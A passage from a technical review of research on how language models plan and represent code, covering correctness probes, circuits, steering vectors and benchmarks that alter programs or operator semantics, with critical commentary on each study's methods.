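The most closely examined case of improvisation is a poem. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Gemma continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" combined the sound of the rhyme with the idea of compulsion in "had to", and they affected the output only at the last word. Earlier research at Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given the same line, represented "rabbit" and "habit" before it started the next line.

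Hanna and Ameisen's stricter definition of planning also requires the model to write words that prepare for the target. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the word "an" is right only because "accountant" follows. In Qwen-3 14B, suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. When they steered the same model towards a new rhyme, it often wrote the rhyme, but steering did not make the preceding words prepare for it any better. They conclude that models of up to 14 billion parameters rarely plan several tokens ahead.

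### Plans for the wrong token

A plan can also lead to a wrong answer. Nainani and colleagues compared Gemma before and after instruction tuning. One exercise asks for the largest number that a list of digits can form, such as 321 from [1, 2, 3]. The tuned model begins with `digits.sort()`, and a feature for `sort` is active before it writes `digits`. In the base model, features for `max` are active instead. It never sorts the digits and gets the answer wrong. The tuned model failed in the same way when the researchers suppressed its `sort` feature.

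For tetrahedral numbers, the base model had features for the correct `2` and for a minus sign, and it wrote the incorrect formula 1 + 2(n − 1). Suppressing the minus-sign feature made it write the correct formula.

The model plans `sort` only two tokens ahead, but that plan determines the algorithm. A model could therefore build a program's structure through a series of short plans, without ever representing the whole structure at once.

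The base model solved all 11 exercises on which the tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model planned. Nainani and colleagues suggest that tuning improves the choice between plans rather than creating the ability to plan. The case studies fit this explanation, but 13 exercises is a very small sample. The researchers had also picked exercises that the tuned model could solve, which put the base model at a disadvantage.

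### Predicting whether unwritten code will work

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) examines whether hidden states contain information about whether the code will be correct, rather than about particular tokens. Qwen3-4B solved 178 of 444 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench on the first attempt. Di Cicco saved the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a linear probe on these states to predict whether the code would pass its tests.

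The probe's AUC (also called AUROC) averaged 0.881 over 50 random splits of the tasks, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Each split used separate tasks for training and testing, and Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training tasks.

Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, so the probe might have been measuring length. To test this, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from the length of the prompt, and subtracted the prediction. The results were:

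| What the probe reads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state with the linear effect of length removed | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

More flexible classifiers did no better with length alone. Length therefore explains only a small part of the result.

### The difficulty of the task

Removing the effect of length doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, and the 444 tasks include easy, medium and hard ones. If there were equal numbers of each, and the model solved 85 per cent of the easy tasks, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 5 per cent of the hard ones, its overall success rate would be 40 per cent, the same as the real rate. With these invented figures, a probe that detected only a task's difficulty group would have an AUC of 0.87.

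Models represent how difficult a problem is. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between a probe's predictions and human difficulty ratings for problems from the contest site Codeforces.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared hidden states with the text of the task. They also used LiveCodeBench, but counted a task as solved if at least one of five attempts passed. Their text-only classifier counts the words in the prompt and gives more weight to rare ones:

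| AUC | Hidden states | Word counts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Counting words works nearly as well as reading the hidden states, and slightly better for one model. This makes it likely that much of Di Cicco's result also comes from recognising kinds of task, since length was a weak control for that.

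On maths problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes predicted a model's failures better than the ratings did. The probes seem to detect which tasks are hard for that particular model, not just which are hard for people. This is useful for deciding when to send a task to a stronger model.

Their signal also weakened when a model reasoned longer before answering. On maths, the AUC for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.64 at its highest, while its accuracy rose from 87 to 92 per cent. This is possibly because a model that writes out its reasoning, or a plan, settles more of the outcome after the prompt ends.

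A probe on the hidden state at the end of a prompt can estimate the model's chance of success, but it can't predict which program the model will write if that depends on which tokens are sampled. The hidden state is the same for every attempt at that prompt, because no tokens have been sampled yet. If a model solves a task in five attempts out of ten, the probe gives all ten the same score.

To tell whether a probe is detecting the task's difficulty or information about the program the model will write, researchers would have to hold the task fixed. They could word one task in several slightly different ways and test whether the probe can predict which wordings lead to working code. They could also train the probe to predict something more specific than success, such as which tests the program will fail.

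*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compared right and wrong answers that a model gave to the same logic puzzle. A probe read the model's hidden states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning and scored the right answer higher 74 per cent of the time. The puzzle's difficulty can't explain this, since it was the same for both answers. However, a language model that read only the text of those 48 tokens did about as well, so the text already contained much of the information. The test used 73 pairs of answers and involved no code.

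Even finished programs are hard to judge with probes. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) reports that the best earlier probes picked a correct program from several candidates for the same task only 41 to 63 per cent of the time. In the paper's own experiments, training probes on pairs of programs that differed only in the bug did not help. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026), probes on the response reached an AUROC of up to 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, which mixes tasks of different difficulty. That is no higher than the best result from prompts alone, although the models differ.

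### Forecasts inside coding agents

A coding agent works in steps. At each one, the model writes some reasoning and a command, such as an edit or a test run, and then receives the output. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded 22,714 runs by two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. The tasks came from SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro, two collections of problems in real software projects. After every edit, the researchers checked four properties of the code:

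- whether it parses or compiles
- whether it passes all of the benchmark's tests
- whether fewer tests fail than at the start
- whether any test that passed at the start now fails

Silva and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states to predict whether the current code passed all the tests (AUC up to 0.83) and whether fewer tests failed (up to 0.84). For predicting whether the code parsed, the best AUC was 0.78 on SWE-Bench-Pro but below 0.60 on SWE-Bench-Verified, where over 92 per cent of versions parsed and the probes had few failures to learn from. Retraining the probes on shuffled labels lowered the AUC to 0.50.

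For the two properties with the highest scores, probes trained on one benchmark and tested on the other reached an AUC of 0.63 to 0.78, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 on the benchmark they were trained on. The signal is therefore not specific to one collection of tasks.

For forecasts, they trained separate probes to predict each property up to 50 steps later. These are approximate results for Laguna-XS.2 on whether the code passes all the tests:

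| AUC | Current code | 25 steps later | 50 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Verified | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| SWE-Bench-Pro | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues call this reach the latent programming horizon and put it at about 25 steps, after which the curve flattens slightly above chance.

The forecasts are less impressive than they seem because code often stays the same for many steps. The median run had 52 steps and only two edits, and each version keeps its label until the next edit. If the code fails its tests now and the agent only reads files for the next 25 steps, a probe that detects the current failure will also correctly predict failure 25 steps later. Jin and Rinard's robot experiments included a baseline that predicts no change, but Silva and colleagues compare their forecasts only with chance. A stricter test would use only cases in which an edit changes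 the label between the forecast and the step it predicts.

Difficulty is a problem here too, because a probe that only detected easy tasks would do better than chance at any distance. That might explain why the curve flattens above 0.50. Shuffling the labels can't rule this out, because it also breaks the link between the labels and difficulty. Transfer can't either, since the signs of an easy task may be similar in both benchmarks. The agent has also often just run some tests, and the output it has read may reveal whether the current code works. Silva and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses the information their probes extract.

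### Changing one letter of the prompt

Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, came closest to holding the task fixed. Each task had one set of tests for whether the code works and another for whether it avoids a particular security flaw. For each token of a prompt, they made 18 altered versions of the prompt, changing one letter of the token, three letters or the whole token. The model always chose the most probable next token, so almost any difference in the result came from the altered prompt.

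In one task, DeepSeek-Coder-33B wrote code to unpack an archive into a folder and included a check that every file would stay inside the folder. When researchers changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the description, the model left out this check, so a malicious archive could write files elsewhere on the computer.

They then trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict which altered prompts would lead to code that was both functional and secure. They trained a separate probe for each combination of model, programming language and security flaw. The mean AUC was about 0.70 for each of the three models.

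This is better evidence than Di Cicco's that the hidden state contains something about the program the model is about to write, because the task is the same throughout. But alterations of the same token can appear in both the training and the test data. If altering a certain word usually spoils the code, a probe can succeed by detecting that the word was altered. Keeping all alterations of a token in the same split would prevent this.

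Flaws in handling input were easier to predict than insecure defaults, with a mean AUC of 0.753 compared with 0.674. Programmers usually fix input flaws by adding a check or a conversion step, while the fix for an insecure default is usually a single choice, such as a stronger algorithm. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model settles the shape of a function before it starts writing, but makes single choices only when it reaches them. Two exceptions fit this explanation. Replacing a weak use of the AES cipher takes several statements, and that flaw had the highest AUC among the insecure defaults, 0.761. An input flaw with a very local fix had the lowest AUC in its group, 0.640.

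Their explanation is plausible, but they sorted the 18 flaws into the two groups by hand. Probes for whether the code would work at all showed the same pattern, so the gap may not be about security decisions. The compiled program state is stronger evidence that models hold some structure before they write code, because Christensen and colleagues changed the program by editing that state.

Sternfeld and colleagues propose testing their explanation by training probes on hidden states from the middle of the code. If they are right, these probes should predict insecure defaults much better than probes on the prompt do, but should predict input flaws only about as well as the prompt probes.

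## Circuits and steering in trained code models

Probes can predict that a model's code will fail, but they can't identify which parts of the model cause the failure. To find those parts, researchers usually choose a position where they know the correct next token and intervene on the components that might produce it. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models to make this easier. The models in this section were trained in the ordinary way, so their circuits are harder to isolate.

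### Copying an argument name

In 2023, researchers traced one of the first circuits for code in a transformer with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The model had learned from English text and Python to continue documentation like this:

```
def plot(self, mode, unit, load, size, files, last):
    """Draw a chart.

    :param load: source of the data
    :param size: number of rows
    :param
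```

The documentation lists arguments in the same order as the function's first line, so the next word should be `files`. The extra arguments `mode` and `unit` make two shortcuts fail. Copying the third argument after `self` would give `load`, and picking the first undocumented argument would give `mode`. The model has to find `size` in the first line and take the argument after it.

The researchers replaced some of the names with random words, then patched activations from the altered run into the original one. If the score of `files` fell, the activation had carried information about the missing names. With the layers numbered from 0, the route is:

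1. In layer 1, an attention head copies the name `size` from the first line to the comma after it.
2. In layer 2, another head copies it from the comma to `files`, where the hidden state now encodes both names.
3. The head from step 1 does a different job at the final `param`. It attends to the word that followed the previous `param`, which is `size`, and copies it to the end of the text.
4. In layer 3, two heads look for the argument that came after `size`. They attend most strongly to `files` and raise its score.

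In the variable lookup that Wu, Geiger and Millière found, an attention head also retrieves a value by the name stored with it.

When the researchers disabled all but eight heads, the model chose the right argument 42 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the full model and 17 per cent for guessing. The circuit therefore explains much, but not all, of this ability. It is also unrelated to what the function computes, since the prompt ends before the function's body begins.

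Some heads made the model worse. Removing two of them from the full model raised its accuracy from 56 to 72 per cent.

### Components that compete

Competition between components may also explain some basic errors. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven models lines such as `print(str(str(482`, which needs `)))`. The models have a separate token for each run of one, two, three or four closing parentheses. The models almost always succeeded when one or two parentheses were missing, but the four GPT-2 models failed every time four were missing.

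Rai and colleagues applied the logit lens separately to the output of each attention head and MLP neuron to see which of the four tokens it favoured. Of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7b, 27 were at least 70 per cent accurate for just one of the four tokens, six for two, and one for all four. The head accurate for all four, in layer 30, was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96 per cent. It mostly attends to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open.

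A neuron can be accurate at a single length without tracking how many parentheses are missing. One that raises the score of `)` on every input is always right when one parenthesis is missing, but pushes the model towards an error when more are missing. Other neurons can't separate similar answers. One in layer 19 raises the score of `)` when its activation is negative, and the scores of both `)))` and `))))` when it is positive. When the line needs four parentheses, this neuron raises the score of the correct answer but also that of `)))`.

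Rai and colleagues conclude that models fail because unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. To test this, they ranked the attention heads by reliability and multiplied the output of the best ones by between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0 to about 100 per cent. Accuracy on one and two parentheses stayed high with the same heads amplified, so the method didn't just favour longer answers.

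Amplifying heads also did little harm to general coding ability. With 20 amplified, CodeLlama solved 49 of HumanEval's 164 problems instead of 50, Pythia solved 18 instead of 17, and Llama 2 solved 28 instead of 19.

These results show that models contained heads that favoured the right answer even when the models gave the wrong one. The results are weaker evidence that unreliable components caused the errors, because the researchers never switched those components off. All the test lines also had the same form, with a number inside nested calls, so the same heads may do worse on ordinary code. In Pythia-6.9b, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough to reach about 100 per cent, so no single group of heads is essential.

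### When a comment contradicts the code

The right number of parentheses depends only on the code, but models also read names and comments, which can be wrong. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, tested this with 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. One function might be:

```
def compute(n):
    # check whether n is even
    return n % 2 == 0
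```

For the input 4, the comment and the code both imply `True`. One altered version changes "even" to "odd" in the comment, and the other changes 0 to 1 in the code. In each version, the comment and the code disagree, and the right answer is whatever the code returns.

Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted the functions' outputs. They were right 73 to 89 per cent of the time when comment and code agreed, and 33 to 64 per cent when they conflicted, an average drop of 39.7 percentage points. Depending on the model and the type of conflict, up to 49 per cent of answers matched the misleading comment or name. When the models wrote unit tests for these functions, the share of correct assertions fell by 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points. Ordinary code would probably mislead the models less often, because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept only conflicts that had misled at least one of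 the four.

They then swapped hidden states between versions, one layer and position at a time. Their measure, recovery, is 0 if a swap leaves the relative scores of the two answers unchanged and 1 if it makes them match the other version's. For output prediction, the medians were:

| Position | Layer with the largest effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or number | 2 | 1.01 |
| Influential tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
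| The last token of the prompt | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The results in the first and last rows are almost inevitable. The two prompts differ only in the changed word, so swapping its hidden state in an early layer is nearly the same as editing the text. In the final layers, the hidden state at the last token determines the answer.

The tokens in between are more informative. In one Qwen run, changing "even" to "odd" had a strong effect at the `0` in the code, so information from the comment had reached the part of the code that the comment contradicted. Half of all runs had at most one such token, but Abdelsalam and colleagues counted a token only if its recovery was at least 0.3, which raises the median.

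The swaps show where information about the conflict is, but not how the model resolves it. They replace entire hidden states, which could hold information from the comment, the code's result or a provisional answer. Abdelsalam and colleagues leave identifying the attention heads and MLPs involved to later work.

### Restoring a mispredicted type

Names can also mislead a model about types. Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, tried to repair such errors in Python and TypeScript, where programmers can leave types out. For example, if a function `is_palindrome(s)` compares `s` with its reverse, the missing type for `s` is `str`.

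Researchers started with real programs for which a model predicted the right type, then made random edits until it got the type wrong. The edits renamed variables or types, or removed other type annotations, none of which changes the right answer. In one 70-line Python program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` made a model predict `Repository`, an invented type, instead of `dict`.

The steering vector for layer ℓ is

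v<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of [h<sub>ℓ</sub>(original program) − h<sub>ℓ</sub>(edited program)]

where h<sub>ℓ</sub> is the hidden state at the last token before the missing type. Lucchetti and Guha added these vectors to five neighbouring layers while the model worked on other edited programs, all of which it got wrong without steering. For TypeScript, steering in the middle layers restored the right type in 50 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on which of five models they used. When the edits only renamed types, it restored up to 80 per cent. Putting two worked examples in the prompt almost always helped less.

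An earlier version of the paper, Lucchetti and Guha (2024), gives exact figures for StarCoderBase-1B on Python:

| Edits | Right type restored (%), Python vector | TypeScript vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | 90 | 85 | 10 |
| Removed annotations | 48 | 38 | 20 |
| Renamed variables | 24 | 24 | 17 |
| All kinds | 36 | 27 | 16 |

Steering vectors from TypeScript work nearly as well on some Python edits as vectors from Python, so what they change is at least partly shared between the two languages. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that models have a robust, shared mechanism for predicting types, which unusual code fails to activate.

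The evidence for this is strongest for edits that renamed types. When the edits renamed variables, the model had to rely more on how the code used each variable, and the steering vector worked only slightly better than a random one.

Steering might have worked on renamed types just by making artificial names less likely. The edits introduced names such as `Type0`, which the model may have predicted too often. Suppressing them would restore many of the original answers in either language, even if the vector didn't help the model infer types. Most of the models were also trained on the original files, so they may have memorized some of the restored answers.

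Steering didn't make predictions more precise. A model might predict `dict` or `any` where a programmer wrote the type `Config`, and the program could still pass the type checker. Steering corrected these imprecise answers less often than answers that caused a type error.

### Features for correct code

Changing one type is much easier than making a whole program work. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) searched for SAE features linked to correctness in Gemma-2-2b. They used MBPP exercises, each with a description and three tests, and read the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The model solved 29.9 per cent of the exercises.

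The features used to predict the outcome were those whose strength differed most between solved and failed exercises. The features used to steer the model were those active much more often for one group than for the other.

The best feature for predicting failure had an F1 score of 0.821, and the best for predicting success had 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng infer that models detect errors reliably but lack a comparable signal for correct code. But F1 depends on how common each outcome is. At this pass rate, always predicting failure gives an F1 of 0.824, slightly higher than the failure feature's score, and always predicting success gives 0.460, slightly lower than the success feature's. Both features had an AUROC of only about 0.6, so neither would be a dependable way to flag incorrect code.

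Adding the best steering direction fixed 4.04 per cent of the failed programs and broke 14.66 per cent of the working ones. At the same pass rate, steering on 1,000 exercises would fix about 28 programs and break about 44. One repaired program was supposed to count how often each character appears in a string. The original gave every character a count of 0, while the steered version used a loop to count them.

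Tahimic and Cheng also changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write to this direction. This broke 83.6 per cent of the working programs, while doing the same for a control feature broke 19.0 per cent. The model often wrote only comments or nothing. The direction therefore seems necessary for writing code in general, and may have little to do with whether the code is right.

A feature might predict errors without being useful for fixing them. It may respond to signs of a difficult task, and weakening the feature wouldn't make the task easier. Failed programs also need different repairs, such as adding a missing loop or correcting an index, but steering adds the same vector every time. Tahimic and Cheng didn't steer with the features that best predicted errors, so their experiments don't show whether those features affect the code.

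Steering seems to work better for choices that apply to many programs in the same way. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) steered three code models towards particular programming languages and libraries. The steering vectors often influenced the choice even when the prompt asked for the opposite. A variable's role has to fit the rest of the program, which may be one reason Vasson and colleagues had so little success steering it.

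### Graphs of single lines

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for errors in individual lines of code using attribution graphs, which trace a single prediction through the model. To build a graph, the method replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a network similar to an SAE that approximates the MLP's output with a few active features. These features become nodes, and each connection is weighted by how much one node contributes to the next. The calculation treats the attention pattern as fixed.

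They made a graph for each line of code that Gemma-2-2B-IT wrote for MBPP exercises in Python, Java and C++. They then reduced each graph to a set of statistics, such as its number of features and how densely they connect, and trained a classifier to predict whether the line was correct. The AUROC scores were:

| Classifier | Python | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Python | 0.799 | 0.622 | 0.571 |
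| Trained on Java | 0.554 | 0.681 | 0.593 |
| Trained on C++ | 0.532 | 0.587 | 0.722 |
| Best rival method | 0.514 | 0.575 | 0.591 |

The Java and C++ classifiers do little better than chance on Python, although He and colleagues call the transfer between languages robust. Classifiers transferred to C++ perform about as well as the best rival method.

The labels cause a bigger problem. GPT-4o labeled the lines and was told to mark every line after the first violation of the task as wrong. If line 4 of a ten-line program is wrong, lines 5 to 10 count as wrong too, even if they are correct. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labeled wrong. They also have more text before them, which probably produces larger graphs, so the classifier could succeed by estimating a line's position. This would fit the rise in AUROC from about 0.80 to 0.92 as programs grew to 30 lines. A classifier given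 only the line number would be a useful comparison.

He and colleagues also describe a model that wrote `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1` in a binary search, which can make the search run forever. If the list is [5] and the target is 3, for example, `high` stays at 0. Suppressing a single feature in the middle layers made the model write the correct line. They interpret this feature as a "greedy matching" heuristic, but one repaired program is weak evidence for that, especially without a comparison with random features.

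### From one token to a whole program

These methods can sometimes explain how a model chooses a token, but a program is a long series of choices that depend on one another. Suppose a model has turned "return the largest number in a list" into the function with the variable `best`. If the request says "smallest" instead, `n > best` becomes `n < best`, and the rest of the function's body can stay the same. A researcher could patch hidden states between the two runs and find out how the changed word affects the comparison symbol. But the loop and the variable are already in the text when the model chooses that symbol, so the experiment can't explain where they came from.

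The earlier choice between writing a loop and writing `return max(numbers)` is harder to study. The two programs don't match token by token, and both are right, so there is no wrong answer to compare scores with. For a similar reason, Abdelsalam and colleagues say their design may not transfer to larger programs, which often lack pairs that differ in only one place.

Attribution graphs don't need matched pairs, but `largest` has several dozen tokens, and each would need its own graph. Someone would then have to work out how each token affects the ones after it. Because the graphs treat attention as fixed, they also can't show why the model attends to a particular word in the description. Even for closing parentheses, Rai and colleagues judged a full circuit impractical because so many components contribute.

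Christensen and colleagues changed whole programs by editing the compiled program state, but their edits don't identify which heads and neurons use that state. Patching could help find them. Researchers could apply the edit that turns a digit sum into a product, which should change the total's starting value from 0 to 1. They could then restore individual heads to their original activations just before the model writes that value. If restoring a head changes the 1 back to a 0, that head would be part of the path from the task to the code.

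## How models behave when code or language rules are changed

Outside researchers can't patch or steer a closed model such as GPT-5, but they can change its input in a controlled way and compare its answers. They can rewrite a program so that it still does the same thing, or keep the program and change the rules of the language.

Changing the line `if n > best:` in `largest` to `if best < n:` doesn't affect the result, so a model that follows the program's meaning should still answer 7 for [3, 7, 5]. A researcher can also leave the line alone and tell the model that `>` means "is less than" in this language. The function then returns the smallest number, 3, but a model that follows the symbol's usual meaning instead of the stated rule will answer 7.

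A Python interpreter would output 7 every time. That is correct for the rewritten code but wrong under the changed rules, because an interpreter can't accept new rules.

### Five ways to rewrite a program

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, had nine models predict what Python functions return. Most of the models could try again after a wrong answer, up to a limit of about five attempts. The researchers then edited the programs in five ways:

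- renaming a variable, so that `best` might become `uoWIfiQc`
- mirroring a comparison, as in `best < n`
- negating a condition and exchanging the `if` and `else` branches
- turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop
- unrolling the end of a loop, so that it stops one or two turns early and the code for those turns follows it

These are results for six of the models on the 479 programs in LiveCodeBench:

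| Correct (%) | Original | Renamed | Mirrored | Branches exchanged | `while` loop | Unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.6 | 46.8 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.4 | 9.4 |
| SemCoder 7B | 48.0 | 62.4 | 48.9 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.6 | 76.6 | 58.5 | 50.7 | 49.1 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 50.5 | 54.7 | 44.1 | 33.2 | 37.8 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 81.0 | 78.3 | 72.4 | 29.0 |
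| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 55.3 | 29.6 |

The other three models, CodeGemma, GraniteCode and Mistral, also did slightly better after renaming and far worse after unrolling. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models lack a stable grasp of what programs mean.

Some of these drops may come from how the researchers counted. The scores seem to be percentages of all the programs, but a program without a suitable loop has no unrolled version. If only 30 per cent of the programs had one, a perfect model would score 30 per cent, about what GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 scored. All nine models kept between 24 and 33 per cent of their original score after unrolling, and a real weakness probably wouldn't affect a small Llama model and Gemini 3 so equally. Chen and colleagues compared equal numbers of loops and unrolled copies and found a much smaller gap.

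The improvement after renaming could also be a counting effect. Each program had up to two renamed versions, so if one correct answer was enough, the models had an extra chance. But counting can't explain why Gemini 3 fell from 100 to 68.1 per cent after renaming, because GPT-5.2's score of 98.5 per cent shows that nearly every program had a renamed version.

Experts also read the explanation behind each correct answer on the original LiveCodeBench programs. They found flawed reasoning behind 55.1 per cent of Llama 3.2's correct answers and 10.3 per cent of Qwen2.5-Coder's, but only 0.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. (These two may have seen the benchmark in training, as Orvalho and Kwiatkowska point out.)

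One of the programs has a loop that runs only while a set has fewer than `n` members. The set starts with one member and `n` is 1, so the loop never runs and the function returns 1. Qwen2.5-Coder's explanation had the loop running once, and its answer was 3. SemCoder got it right, but failed when the researchers renamed the set from `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`.

### Several programs for one task

In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used more natural variation than renaming variables to strings like `eAJMfVcq`. They collected 255 working Python programs that language models had written for 60 problems, about four per problem, and tested whether eight models could predict the output of every version.

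They also wrote questions about values in the middle of a run. In one sample question, a running total stands at 6 when the program reaches the row [10, −1, 5], and the program stops reading a row at −1. The total at that point is 16. The table shows results for five of the models. The first three columns are for direct answers, and the last is for answers after the model wrote out its reasoning:

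| Correct (%) | Every version of a problem | Average version | Questions about the run | The same, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6 | 95.4 | 19.0 | 64.9 |
| o3 | 83.5 | 95.7 | 9.7 | 67.6 |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.9 | 89.8 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 68.0 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 41.8 | 86.8 | 27.7 | 64.7 |

The CoRE paper calls the difference between the first two columns a robustness gap. Occasional errors could also produce this gap. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.4 per cent chance of getting each version right, it would get every version right for about 82 per cent of problems.

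Models also tended to do best on code from their own family. For example, OpenAI's models scored 98.2 per cent on programs by OpenAI models. This might be because the style is familiar, or because the researchers kept only working programs, which means each family's code comes from problems that the family can solve.

They call a correct output with wrong intermediate values "superficial execution". A model can get the output without following the trace, but GPT-5's score of 19 per cent is weak evidence that it does this, because it answered these questions separately and a wrong answer doesn't show how it predicted the output. With reasoning, seven of the eight models scored between 63 and 68 per cent, even though they differ greatly in ability. Ambiguous questions might have limited all their scores, since language models wrote the questions, although people checked them.

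### Giving symbols new meanings

Thimmaiah and colleagues built PLSemanticsBench to test whether models can follow unfamiliar rules. Each prompt contains a program in a small C-like language together with the language's grammar and complete formal semantics. They wrote the semantics in two formats, as small-step rules and as coarser rules for a tool called the K framework.

They also made two altered languages. In one, familiar operators swap meanings, so `+` subtracts, `-` adds, `<` means "greater than" and `==` means "not equal". In the other, characters from the rarely used Caucasian-Albanian script replace the operators and keywords. The prompt defines every symbol in both languages, but only the swapped operators conflict with what a model learned in training.

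Programmers sometimes meet such conflicts in ordinary code. Python lets the author of a class redefine `+`, so `X(10) + X(3)` can produce 7.

Thimmaiah and colleagues illustrate their three tasks with this program:

```
int n;
n = 1;
while (n < 5) {
    if (n > 4) {
        break;
    };
    n = (n + 1);
};
```

The simplest task is to predict the final program state, which is n = 5 under the standard rules. Another is to list the rules that apply to one statement. For `n = (n + 1)`, these are the rules for looking up `n`, adding 1 and storing the result. The hardest is to write out the whole trace, including every rule applied and every intermediate state.

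The researchers first checked that the models could read the notation by having them match rules with English descriptions. Most made almost no mistakes, and the weakest scored 80 to 90 per cent. The table below shows how six of the eleven models tested did on the final-state task, with 162 short human-written programs and small-step rules. The others were two Qwen2.5 models, GPT-4o-mini and two more DeepSeek models.

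| Final state correct (%) | No rules given | Standard rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct answer | 32 | 25 | 5 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with reasoning | 75 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

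In their summary, Thimmaiah and colleagues report accuracy of up to 90 per cent, with drops of as much as 40 to 60 points. The drops for individual models varied much more widely. Swapping the operators lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by one point and DeepSeek-Qwen's by 92.

DeepSeek-Qwen's results are the clearest sign of interference from training. It got 77 per cent of the programs right with new symbols, so it could read and apply the rules, but it got only 3 per cent right when familiar symbols were given different roles. Reasoning tripled Llama's accuracy under the standard rules but didn't help with swapped operators, perhaps because the model worked through the program carefully but used the wrong rules.

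Habit doesn't fully explain the results, however. QwQ scored 7 per cent on swapped operators when the prompt gave small-step rules, but 71 per cent when it gave the rules in the K format, even though the operators had the same new meanings in both.

Even Gemini made many errors on longer programs. The researchers used a fuzzer, a tool that generates random programs, to make 165 programs with a median length of 794 lines. Gemini's accuracy on these was 69 per cent with the standard rules, 39 per cent with swapped operators and 47 per cent with new symbols. An answer counted as wrong if even one variable was wrong, and Gemini still got 71 per cent of the variables right with swapped operators.

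Models lost much less accuracy when they only had to list the rules for one statement. With K rules, swapping the operators lowered DeepSeek-Qwen's accuracy from 79 to 66 per cent on this task, compared with a drop from 93 to 21 per cent on final states. A model can probably find many of the rules by matching the symbol in the program with the same symbol in the rules, without calculating anything.

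Only four models wrote any completely correct traces, and the best result was 35 per cent, from Gemini. Unfamiliar meanings explain little of this failure, because Gemini scored only 32 per cent with the standard small-step rules. The scoring is also strict. A typical trace has 20 steps, and a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time would get all 20 right only 36 per cent of the time.

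### Predicting whether a program runs

In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) made the task easier. A model tested on their benchmark, PrEx, predicts whether a program runs successfully and, if not, which rule it breaks. They took 491 programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty copies of each. The faults are a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, division by zero, taking a remainder by zero, and using an undeclared variable.

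They tested open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The three strongest were almost perfect on short programs with the standard small-step rules, but not with altered ones:

| Correct (%) | Standard rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 98 | 71 | 88 |
| Ministral 3 14B, with reasoning | 99 | 78 | 89 |
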